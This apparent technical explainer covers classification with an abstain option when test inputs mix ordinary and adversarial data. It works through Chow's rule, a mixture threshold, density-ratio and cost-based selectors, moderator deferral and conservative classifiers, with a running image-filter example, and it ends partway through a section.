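# Learning with an abstain option when test data mix ordinary and adversarial inputs

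## A classifier that may decline, facing ordinary and hostile inputs

Classification with an abstain option is machine learning in which a program that sorts inputs into categories may also decline to answer. A diagnostic tool or spam filter, for example, can pass the inputs it declines to a person or to a slower, more expensive system. Researchers also call abstaining "rejecting" an input or answering "I don't know". The option matters most when some inputs differ from the training data, either because the world has changed or because someone is trying to fool the program.

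*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses a website's filter for explicit images to illustrate hostile inputs. The filter's developers trained it on many photographs labeled "normal" or "explicit". The filter can publish an upload, block it, or send it to a human moderator.

A photograph of a parked car resembles thousands of training images, and the filter publishes it. The filter errs on about one in fifty ordinary images. A museum visitor's picture of a nude statue is also familiar, but the people who labelled the training set called some such pictures explicit and others normal, so either answer could be wrong. A still from a thermal camera resembles nothing in the training set, but the filter will still label it, possibly with high confidence. A spammer may upload an explicit picture with a large coloured rectangle over part of it and, if it gets through once,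 upload it ten thousand times. Yuan and colleagues found in 2019 that real spammers use conspicuous distortions like this, whereas most research on adversarial examples concerns changes too small for a person to notice.

A moderator should look at the statue, the thermal still and the spammer's picture, but doesn't need to look at the car. The filter must use only the pixels to decide which images to refer to the moderator.

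### The mixture and the price of abstaining

The filter is a *selective classifier*, which pairs a classifier with a selector that decides for each input whether to release the classifier's label or abstain. The survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) writes the pair as (f, g), with g(x) = 1 when the selector releases the label and g(x) = 0 when it abstains.

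Two distributions describe what reaches it. The training distribution P gives the probability of each image under ordinary use, and the car and the statue both come from P. An outside distribution A produces everything else, including the thermal still and the spammer's picture. If a fraction ε of uploads comes from A (the *outside share*), the whole stream follows the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εA.

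The lower-case letters p, a and q stand for the corresponding densities, so p(x) measures how likely the input x is under P. An input from P is *in-distribution*, and an input from A is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), whether a spammer designed it or it simply came from a new kind of camera.

Each abstention incurs a fixed loss c, while a wrong prediction incurs a loss of 1 and a right one incurs none. For the image filter, we set c = 0.1, so ten referrals to the moderator incur the same loss as one mistake. We assume an error rate of 0.02 on ordinary inputs and 1 on adversarial ones. An error rate of 1 is pessimistic but plausible, since a spammer has no reason to keep sending pictures that the filter blocks.

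How likely is it that a given upload x came from A? The mixture produces x with density q(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) + εa(x), and the part that A contributes is εa(x). The *OOD probability* is therefore

r(x) = εa(x)/q(x) = 1 − (1 − ε)p(x)/q(x).

The right-hand form is convenient because it does not contain a(x), and nobody running a filter knows how the spammer chooses his pictures. It uses only the outside share and a *density ratio*, which compares how probable the same input is under two distributions. If a picture is ten times as common in this month's uploads as in the training data, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is 10.

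Suppose 1% of uploads come from a spammer, and one picture x makes up a fifth of the spammer's uploads but only one in a thousand ordinary uploads. Then q(x) = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299, and r(x) = 0.002/0.00299, or about 0.67. If the spammer sent that picture only one time in a thousand, as ordinary users do, r(x) would fall to 0.01, even though the picture is the same. OOD probability concerns where an input came from, and a strange appearance is only one kind of evidence about that.

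### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

The classifier should abstain on the statue and on the thermal still, but for different reasons. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call abstaining on inputs like the statue *ambiguity rejection*, which means the classifier cannot recover the right label in that region even though the training data cover it. This can happen because the classes overlap, perhaps since the inputs lack some feature that would separate them, or because the developers chose too simple a family of classifiers, such as straight lines where the true boundary curves. More data of the same kind would not fix either problem.

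Abstaining on the thermal still is *novelty rejection*. The input lies too far from anything in the training set, or, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) puts it, in a region with "little or no training data". Hendrickx and colleagues list gaps in the training set, broken sensors and gradual drift among the causes, and they also include deliberately misleading inputs in this category. The category fits the coloured rectangle better than it fits an ordinary-looking picture that a spammer has searched for because the filter happens to misclassify it.

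Ruggieri and Pugnana tie the same division to a distinction from statistics. Ambiguity rejection deals with *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness that no further knowledge removes, and novelty rejection deals with a part of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The two surveys differ on how to classify the effect of an ill-chosen family of classifiers. Hendrickx and colleagues count it as a source of ambiguity, but Ruggieri and Pugnana class the resulting uncertainty as epistemic, because a better choice would remove it. For someone building a selector, a simpler question is probably more useful: whether the training data contained enough inputs like this one for the classifier's confidence to be informative.

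Classifiers are often highly confident about inputs unlike any in their training data. The online essay *Open-Category Classification* explains this geometrically. A two-class classifier divides the space of possible inputs into two parts, each far larger than the region the training data occupy. A point deep inside either part gets a confident label, even if it is far from every training example.

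In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a network to tell normal from abnormal brain recordings (electroencephalograms, or EEGs), using two-second segments from a hospital collection of more than 2,300 people. They then made a corrupted copy of each test segment by resampling it to 200 measurements a second, when the network was designed for 100. This mismatch is a common accident in practice.

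They compared two rules for abstaining. The confidence rule declined a segment when the network's estimated chance of being right, after calibration, fell below 60%. The novelty rule used only a separate generative model, trained on the recordings without their labels, to measure how well a segment fitted the training data. Its threshold was meant to decline about 1% of intact segments. In the table, *coverage* is the fraction of segments that received a prediction, and accuracy is over those segments only.

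| Rule for abstaining | Intact only: coverage | Intact only: accuracy | Intact and corrupted: coverage | Intact and corrupted: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Low confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Novelty | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Each corrupted segment had an intact twin, so the fall in accuracy from 80.5% to 67.5% implies an accuracy of about 54.5% on the corrupted half, not much better than guessing. The confidence rule barely helped there. Bomatter and Gouk found that an intact segment had a higher confidence score than a corrupted one in only about 38% of comparisons, so this corruption tended to raise the network's confidence. The novelty rule removed almost all the corrupted segments but barely helped with the hard intact ones.

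This is good evidence that the two grounds for abstaining need separate measurements, but weaker evidence that novelty detection works in general. The corruption in the table is severe, and nobody chose it to defeat the detector. On a milder corruption, a slight change to the filter that removes slow brain waves, the same detector ranked corrupted segments above intact ones only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

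### Why good accuracy under P does not carry over

Learning theory offers guarantees for ordinary inputs that depend on how flexible the family of candidate classifiers is. Flexibility is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that label one interval of a line positive and the rest negative can label any two points in all four ways. They cannot label the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative, so their VC dimension is 2. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, recall the standard result that if the true labelling belongs to a family of VC dimension d, then any member of the family that fits n correctly labelled examples has an error rate of roughly d/n on future inputs from P, up to logarithmic factors.

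The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from P. The error rate under P weights each input x by p(x), so inputs with p(x) = 0 don't affect it. Two classifiers that agree wherever P puts any probability and disagree everywhere else therefore have the same error under P, but on a two-class problem one of them is right about A exactly where the other is wrong. For the image filter with an outside share of 5%, always answering gives an overall error of 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069 if it gets every outside input wrong, more than three times the error its developers measured. More training data from P can reduce the 0.019 contributed by inputs from P but doesn't change the 0.05 contributed by outside inputs.

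The classifiers that agree with every training label form the *version space*. If an interval classifier is trained on positives at 3 and 5 and negatives at 1 and 8, its version space holds every interval that starts between 1 and 3 and ends between 5 and 8, and these intervals differ only in how they label points in those two gaps. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a well-known parable with the same structure in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). The US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks in the training photographs turn out to be in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network has learned to measure brightness. "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" both fit every label, and the training set has no Soviet tank under cloud or American tank in sunshine to distinguish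 them. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that detects when the training data leave a label ambiguous and asks for clarification.

Kalai and Kanade point out that the natural rule of abstaining wherever members of the version space disagree can mean abstaining on every test input, even when P and Q are the same distribution. This can happen because a rich family nearly always has some member that fits the training data but labels the next point differently from the others.

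A classifier can manage without abstaining if the density ratio is bounded. If no input is more than k times as probable under Q as under P, each mistake's weight grows by at most a factor of k, so the error under Q is at most k times the error under P. With k = 3, the filter's error of 0.02 under P becomes at most 0.06 under Q. An adversary breaks this assumption by choosing inputs where p(x) is tiny or zero.

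Without such a limit the answer is no, and Goldwasser and colleagues give two short arguments. If P puts all its probability on a single point, the training data contain only that point's label, so a classifier that must answer everywhere can only guess on other inputs. And if a classifier makes even one mistake, an adversary who finds it can fill the test set with copies of that input, raising the error rate to 100%. The second argument applies even to a filter that is excellent by every ordinary measure. The same failure can happen without an adversary. In their example, a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019 is later given a run of COVID cases that look unremarkable individually.

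*Covariate shift* is the assumption that the inputs may change but their correct labels do not. It holds for the image filter when spammers invent new kinds of explicit picture, and fails if the law changes what counts as explicit. Most of the theory of abstaining under changed inputs relies on this assumption, but it is weak on its own. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with points at small equal steps along a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. No point changes its label, so covariate shift holds. The learner uses thresholds, which label everything below some cut 1 and everything else 0. One threshold fits the training data perfectly, and another fits the test data perfectly. Every stretch of the line also holds nearly the same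 share of each distribution. Yet a threshold that fits the training data gets almost every test point wrong.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove that covariate shift and this kind of closeness are not enough for any algorithm to guarantee success, even if it can inspect unlabelled test inputs. Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner similarly showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012) that, without strong prior knowledge about the task, guarantees under covariate shift require prohibitively large training samples.

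The example also shows that whether two distributions are close depends on how distance is measured. The two distributions look almost identical when compared over intervals of the line. *Total variation distance*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, compares them over every possible set of inputs. Here it equals 1, because no point occurs in both. If the training data hold only lower-case letters and half the test data are capitals, the distance is 0.5. In the mixture, Q differs from P only in the share ε drawn from A, so the distance between P and Q is ε times the distance between P and A. It is therefore at most ε, whatever the adversary sends.

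Abstaining makes a guarantee possible, but a guarantee of few errors is useless on its own, because a filter that sends every upload to a moderator makes no errors. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore limit both errors under the test distribution Q and abstentions under the training distribution P. They set no fixed limit on abstentions under Q, because when most test inputs are hostile, abstaining on most of them may be right.

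### From character readers to arbitrary test inputs

The reject option is nearly as old as machine pattern recognition. C. K. Chow's 1957 design for a character-reading machine had one output for each character and another for "reject". It needed known statistics for the characters and the noise, so it was suited to smudged digits but not to unfamiliar symbols. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rejection rule, which is to abstain when the probability of error exceeds the penalty for abstaining, and worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. In 2008 Li, Littman and Walsh proposed "self-aware" learning, in which a program answers only when all its surviving hypotheses agree. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in a 2014 research agenda on aligning AI with human interests, used the name *inductive ambiguity identification* for the problem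 of spotting cases that past data leave undecided. Taylor and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it the first of eight topics in their 2016 agenda, which called for systems that detect test cases "highly under-determined from the training data" and query a person only when necessary. They had in mind guarantees as strong as no significant mistakes after some initial period, but they saw that an adversary was an obstacle. If the Soviets learned of a tank detector and started disguising their tanks, test data would no longer resemble training data and the existing guarantees would no longer hold, as had already happened with spam. In 2020 Goldwasser and colleagues supplied the first substantial guarantees for arbitrary test inputs, covering every family of bounded VC dimension. Previously none existed even for intervals on a line. A year later Kalai and Kanade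 recast the problem in Chow's terms, with a fixed penalty for each abstention.

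## Setting the costs and deriving the rule

On each input, a selector can either answer and risk a mistake or abstain and incur a loss of c. The loss over a test stream is the average of the losses on single inputs, so a selector that chooses the option with the lower loss on every input has the lowest average loss any selector can reach.

### Chow's rule

Suppose first that every input comes from P. Write P(y | x) for the probability that y is the correct label of x. Answering y has expected loss 1 − P(y | x). The best answer is the most probable label, and its expected loss is

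e_in(x) = 1 − max_y P(y | x).

Chow's rule is to abstain when e_in(x) > c and to give the most probable label otherwise. When e_in(x) = c, either choice is equally good, so the best selector never needs to choose at random, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. If 70% of labellers call pictures like the nude statue normal, the filter's best answer has an expected error of 0.3. That is three times the cost of asking a moderator, so the filter should abstain.

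With two labels, the rule divides the probability scale into three ranges. At c = 0.1, the filter labels a picture "explicit" when the probability that it is explicit is above 0.9, labels it "normal" when that probability is below 0.1, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.93 and 0.99 give the same label. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use this to train classifiers that determine which side of each threshold an input falls on without estimating the probability itself.

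With two labels, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so if the loss c for abstaining is above 0.5, abstaining is always worse than predicting that label. With K labels, the limit on c is 1 − 1/K.

Chow's rule also assumes that the selector has the true P(y | x), but real selectors use estimates. Hendrickx and colleagues advise against applying the threshold c directly to estimated scores. They prefer to choose it using the costs and the classifier's measured trade-off between true and false positives. This corrects for scores that are too high or too low on ordinary inputs, but data from P cannot show how the scores behave on inputs from A.

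### The rule for a mixture

Now let some inputs come from A. The selector sees x but not its source. With probability 1 − r(x) the input came from P, where an answer has expected error e_in(x), and with probability r(x) it came from A, where the expected error is e_out(x). The classifier should predict when

(1 − r)·e_in + r·e_out ≤ c.

The left side is the probability of a mistake on x under the whole test distribution Q. The mixture rule is therefore Chow's rule with the error measured under Q instead of P.

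If the correct label depends only on the picture, the filter is either right or wrong about a given upload, whoever sent it. The designer doesn't know which, so e_in and e_out are the error rates the designer should expect for ordinary and outside uploads. Among ordinary pictures that look alike to the selector, the filter may misclassify perhaps 2%. A spammer who has searched for the filter's mistakes sends only pictures it misclassifies. The probability r is then the fraction of uploads that come from outside, among all those that look alike to the selector.

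When e_out is larger than e_in, the rule becomes a threshold on the OOD probability. The left side equals e_in + r(e_out − e_in), so the classifier should predict when r is at most

r* = (c − e_in)/(e_out − e_in).

The threshold matters only when c lies between the two errors. All the cases are as follows.

| Expected errors on x | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|
| Both at most c | Predict, whatever r is |
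| Both above c | Abstain, whatever r is |
| e_in at most c, e_out above c | Predict if r ≤ r* |
| e_out at most c, e_in above c | Predict if r ≥ r* |

In the last case, which is unusual but possible, evidence that the picture came from a spammer makes the answer safer. Suppose pictures of a certain kind are explicit 60% of the time when they come from ordinary users and always explicit when they come from a spammer. The answer "explicit" then has e_in = 0.4 and e_out = 0. Dividing by the negative number e_out − e_in reverses the inequality, so with c = 0.1 the filter should answer only if r is at least 0.75.

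In the running example e_in = 0.02, e_out = 1 and c = 0.1, so

r* = 0.08/0.98 ≈ 0.082.

The filter should refer a picture to the moderator once the chance that it came from outside reaches about one in twelve. Most pictures near this threshold are ordinary, but the rule refers them anyway because a mistake is ten times as bad as a referral.

The same threshold can be expressed in terms of how common the picture is in each source. From the definition of r(x), the odds that x came from A are r/(1 − r) = [ε/(1 − ε)] · a(x)/p(x). Setting r = r* gives the condition for predicting:

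a(x)/p(x) ≤ [(1 − ε)/ε] · (c − e_in)/(e_out − c).

The last fraction is 0.08/0.9, or about 0.089. When 1% of uploads come from outside, the limit is 99 × 0.089 = 8.8, so a picture has to be almost nine times as common among outside uploads as among ordinary ones before the filter abstains. When the outside share is 10%, the limit falls to 0.8, and the filter abstains even on a picture that is equally common in both sources. Because the limit changes with the outside share even when the classifier and the picture stay the same, a selector with a fixed threshold on strangeness is right for only one outside share.

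Many selectors compare the test stream with the training data, so they measure q(x)/p(x) instead. The limits for this ratio are 1.08 for an outside share of 1% and 0.98 for 10%. With a 1% share, the filter should abstain on a picture that is 8% more common in the test stream than in training, and few density-ratio estimates are that precise.

### What identifying the source is worth

The filter can lower its cost by telling outside inputs from ordinary ones. When 10% of uploads are outside inputs, always predicting costs 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118 per upload, and always abstaining costs 0.1. A selector that abstains on exactly the outside inputs costs 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028.

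| Outside share | Always predict | Always abstain | Abstain exactly on outside inputs | Saving over the cheaper fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0298 | 0.1 | 0.0208 | 0.009 |
| 5% | 0.069 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| 10% | 0.118 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.072 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

If a selector learns nothing from the input, r(x) = ε everywhere, so the better fixed policy switches from answering everything to referring everything when ε reaches r*, at about 8.2%. Telling outside inputs from ordinary ones helps most around that point, where neither fixed policy is good. It helps less at 1%, because there are few outside inputs to catch, and at 50%, because referring everything is already right half the time.

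No real selector identifies the source perfectly. In the running example, catching an outside input reduces the loss by 0.9, the difference between a mistake and a referral, while wrongly referring an ordinary input adds 0.08. Suppose a detector flags 80% of outside inputs and 20% of ordinary ones. At an outside share of 10%, abstaining on flagged inputs reduces the loss to 0.060, well below either fixed policy. At 1%, the loss is 0.038, which is worse than the 0.030 of a filter with no detector, because false alarms outnumber catches by about 25 to one.

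Kalai and Kanade use perfect identification as the benchmark for their method. They prove that when an adversary replaces some of the test inputs, the method's loss is at most c times the replaced fraction, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

### Separate prices for the two kinds of input

A single price c treats every abstention alike. A site owner may feel differently about the moderator's time when the picture turns out to be spam, and may not want to estimate the outside share at all. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, set one price, c_in, for abstaining on an ordinary input and another, c_out, for answering an outside one. Misclassifying an ordinary input costs 1 − c_in − c_out, and abstaining on an outside input is free. They average the first and third losses over P and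 the second over A, so ε doesn't appear. The best selector abstains when

(1 − c_in − c_out)·e_in(x) + c_out·a(x)/p(x) > c_in.

When c_out is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's rule with threshold c_in/(1 − c_in). When c_in and c_out sum to 1, mistakes on ordinary inputs have zero weight, and the rule rejects any input whose density ratio a(x)/p(x) exceeds c_in/c_out. The general rule adds the two grounds for abstaining, so it can reject an input that is both moderately ambiguous and moderately suspicious.

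The costs still depend on the outside share. To reproduce the mixture rule for the image filter, c_in and c_out must both be 0.083 when the outside share is 10%. When the share is 1%, c_in must be 0.090 and c_out 0.008. An owner who keeps these costs fixed therefore also assumes a fixed outside share.

Narasimhan and colleagues use their rule to show how badly Chow's rule can do when it is based only on error under P. Their examples involve a class missing from the training data. If there are ten known classes, all equally likely for every input, and one unseen class, a classifier trained on the known classes gives every input a confidence of 0.1.

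- If the selector rejects confidences below 0.05, it accepts every input. Let each input belong to the unseen class with probability 0.99, and the best rule rejects every one.
- If the selector rejects confidences below 0.5, it rejects every input. Let the probability of the unseen class be 0.01, and the best rule accepts every one.

The printed proof swaps "accept" and "reject". In both cases the confidence gives no information about the unseen class, so for any fixed threshold, some distribution makes the selector wrong every time.

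These examples are less damaging than they look because they use costs for which c_in + c_out = 1. In the second, the classifier picks one of ten equally likely classes and is wrong about 90% of the time. Accepting its answers is optimal only because the costs don't account for those mistakes. With a cost of c = 0.1 for any abstention and 1 for any mistake, Chow's rule would correctly reject everything.

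The underlying problem remains when the costs are realistic. Suppose a picture is violent with probability 0.9, normal with probability 0.095 and explicit with probability 0.005, and the filter's training data contained no violent pictures. The filter has only the normal and explicit classes, so it rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and reports "normal" with confidence 0.95. Chow's rule then gives an expected error of 0.05, so the filter publishes the picture, though "normal" is wrong with probability 0.905. The more likely the unseen class is, the more rescaling raises the confidence. Narasimhan and colleagues find that the best rule for detecting an unseen class can even be to reject when the reported confidence is *above* a threshold that varies with the input.

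### Limits on rates instead of prices

Costs are hard to set when the losses come in different units, such as a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) compares three definitions of a good selector.

Their cost-based model has separate losses for rejecting an ordinary input (k₁), answering an outside one (k₂) and rejecting an outside one (k₃). The best selector abstains when

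e_in(x) + (k₂ − k₃)·[ε/(1 − ε)]·a(x)/p(x) > k₁.

Setting k₁ = k₃ = c and k₂ = e_out gives the mixture rule. The value of k₃ matters little for the image filter. At an outside share of 1%, removing the penalty for rejecting spam (k₃ = 0) would lower the limit on a(x)/p(x) only from 8.8 to 7.9.

The other two models replace the costs with limits. In the first, the selector must accept at least a certain fraction of ordinary inputs and at most a certain fraction of outside ones. The best selector within these limits has the lowest error on the ordinary inputs it accepts. This model doesn't require the outside share, ε. The second keeps the minimum for ordinary inputs but replaces the maximum for outside ones with a minimum *precision*, the fraction of accepted inputs that are ordinary. Precision depends on ε, so this model suits an owner who knows ε and cares about the mix of accepted inputs.

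Franc and colleagues prove that all three models lead to the same kind of selector. It abstains when e_in(x) + μ·a(x)/p(x), the expected error plus a weighted density ratio, exceeds a threshold λ. The models differ only in how they set μ and λ, and in whether the selector may need to randomise its decision on inputs exactly at the threshold. In a test on synthetic data, they required selectors to accept at least 70% of ordinary inputs and at most 20% of outside ones. A selector that used only the density ratio had an error of 15.7% on accepted ordinary inputs, while one that was free to weigh both terms had an error of 13.3%. A selector that used only the expected error could not meet the limits.

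Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, studied a selector that must accept a minimum fraction of ordinary inputs. It minimises a weighted sum of its error on the ordinary inputs it accepts and the fraction of outside inputs it accepts. They see an advantage in not having to specify the outside share, which is usually unknown and often changes. But the weights still imply something about that share. With equal weights and a 90% minimum, the density ratio has weight μ = 0.9. For the image filter, the mixture rule gives that weight only if half of all uploads come from outside. At an outside share of 1%, the right weight is about 0.009, a hundred times smaller. Equal weights may suit a benchmark with as many outside inputs as ordinary ones, but on a website where spam is rare they would send many harmless pictures to the moderator.

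### Choosing the cost of abstaining

When all the losses can be expressed in money, c is the extra cost of abstaining rather than answering correctly, divided by the extra cost of answering wrongly rather than correctly. If a wrong label costs the site £2 in complaints and clean-up, and a moderator's decision costs 20p, c is 0.1, assuming the moderator is always right. If the moderator mislabels 4% of the pictures referred, c rises to 0.14 and the filter's threshold r* rises from 0.082 to 0.122.

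An error in c, the cost of a referral, changes r* moderately and the limit on the density ratio a(x)/p(x) more. Doubling c from 0.1 to 0.2 moves r* to 0.184 and, at an outside share of 1%, raises the limit from 8.8 to 22. If c falls below 0.02, the filter should abstain on everything, because its error rate on ordinary inputs already exceeds c.

Mistakes may also have different costs. Suppose publishing an explicit picture costs 1 and blocking a normal one costs 0.3. If a picture is explicit with probability s, publishing has expected loss s and blocking has expected loss 0.3(1 − s). With an abstention cost of c = 0.1, the filter should publish when s is below 0.1, block when s is above 0.67 and abstain in between. If both mistakes cost 1, it should block only when s is above 0.9. The derivation is the same as before, except that the lowest expected loss of any answer replaces the error probability.

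A team's choice of abstention rate can imply how bad it considers an abstention relative to a wrong answer, even if the team has never stated this. If a selector rejects inputs whose error probability exceeds a threshold t, lowering t slightly rejects more inputs, each of which had a chance t of being wrong. So the steepness of a graph of wrong answers against rejections, both as fractions of all inputs, equals the threshold in use at each point. Chow found this relation in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) uses it to connect error rates with rejection thresholds. If moving from 10% to 12% abstention would reduce wrong answers from 1.5% to 1.2% of inputs, each extra abstention would prevent 0.15 wrong answers on average. A team that declines this change treats an abstention as more than 0.15 times as bad as a wrong answer.

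Owners often prefer to set a target, such as answering as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate on answered inputs below 1%, or answering at least 95% of inputs with as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved in 2021 that, when all inputs come from one distribution, both targets lead to Chow's rule with some threshold, apart from ties. With a mixture, a coverage target can force bad decisions. If the outside share rises to 10%, a filter that must answer 95% of all uploads has to answer at least half of the outside ones, and its loss cannot fall below 0.073 even with perfect identification. Setting a minimum answer rate for ordinary inputs alone, as the two later schemes of Franc and colleagues do, avoids this.

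### When a fixed cost is a poor model

The cost of abstaining can vary by input. A moderator judges a photograph in seconds but may need ten minutes for a video. The rule still applies because it compares two losses on one input at a time. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes Chow's rule with a cost c(x) in place of c, and the mixture rule changes in the same way. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats abstention as a special case of a problem in which the classifier can pass an input to any of several experts with different costs and abilities; a fixed c corresponds to a single expert with the same cost on every input.

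Costs that depend on the other inputs are harder to allow for. At c = 0.1, referring all ten thousand copies of the spammer's picture would cost the site as much as a thousand mistakes. But a moderator who has judged the first copy can settle the rest at once, so the real cost of abstaining on the batch is far lower than the model's figure.

A shortage of reviewers, by contrast, raises the cost of abstaining. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. If the classifier abstained on only 1% of them, a reviewer working 160 hours a month would have about 14 seconds for each. Once reviewers have no time left, referring one more input means leaving another unreviewed, so the real cost of an abstention is the loss that the other review would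 have prevented. Suppose the image filter has an outside share of 10% but its moderators can check only 3% of uploads. Even if the filter identifies outside inputs perfectly, 7% of uploads are outside inputs that nobody reviews, and the loss is 0.091 instead of 0.028. The filter should then refer the inputs with the highest expected loss and ignore the nominal abstention cost of 0.1.

Lykouris and Weng model the delay directly. In their model, a harmful post does damage for as long as it stays in view, and a referred post waits in a queue. Fixed thresholds overfill the queue at busy times and leave reviewers idle at quiet ones. Their method estimates the harm a post would do over its lifetime if nobody reviewed the machine's decision. It refers the post only if that harm, suitably weighted, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting, so the longer the queue, the greater the harm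 needed to justify a referral. They measure the loss in excess of a benchmark with the same reviewing capacity. For a policy that uses only the machine or only the reviewers, this excess can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view, but for their method it grows no faster than the square root of that time. In their simulations, the method also did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue. The model assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly, which is probably untrue when they are overworked.

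In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) drop that assumption for fraud detection. They estimate each analyst's chance of error on each case, then assign all the cases together to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. With teams of nine simulated analysts, this reduced misclassification costs by 8.4% on average. The gain is modest, and real analysts may be less predictable than simulated ones.

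A fixed abstention cost also leaves out what the classifier learns from a referral. Reviewers' decisions become training labels, so a post that nobody reviews provides no label. Lykouris and Weng therefore also send posts to review when their labels could change how the classifier treats later posts of the same type. They allow only one such post in the queue at a time, so that collecting labels doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity.

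## Choosing a rule when errors on unfamiliar inputs are unknown

The mixture rule needs e_out(x), the expected error on an outside input, but training labels come only from P and give no direct evidence about it. For an input with e_in = 0.02, setting e_out to 1 gives the threshold r* = 0.082 used so far, and setting it to 0.5 gives 0.167. If e_out is 0.1 or less, the filter should never abstain on this input. Always assuming e_out = 1 is cautious but too pessimistic for an input such as a picture of a parked car, which the filter labels correctly whoever uploads it.

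Jessica Taylor, lead author of the 2016 agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more selective kind of pessimism that year, called *conservative classifiers*. Taylor's example is a program that makes moral judgments, which is trained on ordinary dilemmas and then asked whether to cover the universe with tiny smiley faces. Nobody knows how likely it is to be wrong about that, but its average error on ordinary questions is known, and this limits how often it can be wrong about any question common in training. *Ambiguity Detection*, a later essay on the same problem, lists conservative classifiers among earlier ways of rejecting inputs too far from the training data.

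Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer on x is wrong, whoever sent x. Taylor assumes that e is unknown except that its average under P is at most some number b, which is 0.02 for the image filter. She also assumes that the system knows p and can predict q. (Estimating their ratio from data is a problem of its own.) The system chooses a policy π(x), the probability of using the classifier on x, and its expected loss is

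Σ q(x)[π(x)e(x) + (1 − π(x))c].

The aim is to make this loss as small as possible under the worst e that the bound allows.

### Deriving the policy

Start with a limit on the loss from wrong answers. Whatever e turns out to be, Σ q(x)π(x)e(x) must not exceed d·b, where d is a number to choose later. This looks like a condition on the whole policy, but it is equivalent to a separate condition on each input:

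q(x)π(x) ≤ d·p(x).

To see why, suppose a policy breaks this condition at an input x*. If all the permitted error falls there, e(x*) = b/p(x*) and e is zero everywhere else. The average error under P is exactly b, but the loss from wrong answers is b·q(x*)π(x*)/p(x*), which is more than d·b. Conversely, if the condition holds at every input, multiplying both sides by e(x) and summing over inputs shows that the loss from wrong answers is at most d times the average error under P, and so at most d·b.

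No input's condition involves any other input, so the system can simply use the classifier as often as each condition allows:

π(x) = min(1, d·p(x)/q(x)).

It remains to choose d. The worst-case loss of this policy is

c·Σ max(0, q(x) − d·p(x)) + d·b.

The sum is the probability of abstaining. Raising d reduces this probability but allows more errors. The two effects balance when the fraction of *ordinary* inputs with q(x)/p(x) above d equals b/c. For the image filter, b/c is 0.2, so d should be set so that one in five ordinary uploads has a density ratio above it. If P and Q are the same, every ratio is 1, d is 1, and the filter answers on every input. If b is greater than c, the best d is zero and the filter always abstains.

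Taylor's costs have no upper limit, and b/p(x*) can exceed 1, but an error probability cannot. This limit does not matter when c is at most 1. The hardest e for any policy equals c on the fraction b/c of ordinary inputs with the highest density ratios and zero on the rest, so it never exceeds c.

The policy can also be written in terms of r(x), the probability that x is OOD. Since p(x)/q(x) = (1 − r(x))/(1 − ε), the classifier answers every input with r(x) up to some threshold. Above the threshold, it answers with a probability proportional to 1 − r(x), the chance that the input is ordinary. Kalai and Kanade later proved a bound of the same form without assuming that p and q are known.

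Taylor had already used the per-input condition for *quantilizers*, agents that choose at random from the top-rated fraction of ordinary actions instead of taking the highest-rated one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates quantilizers with the example of a program built only to make money on the stock market, which might also crash the market.

### Common and rare pictures

Suppose the filter sorts pictures into a common kind and a rare kind, and 10% of uploads come from outside.

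| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary uploads (P) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Share of outside uploads (A) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of all uploads (Q) | 0.911 | 0.089 |
| Density ratio q/p | 0.92 | 8.9 |

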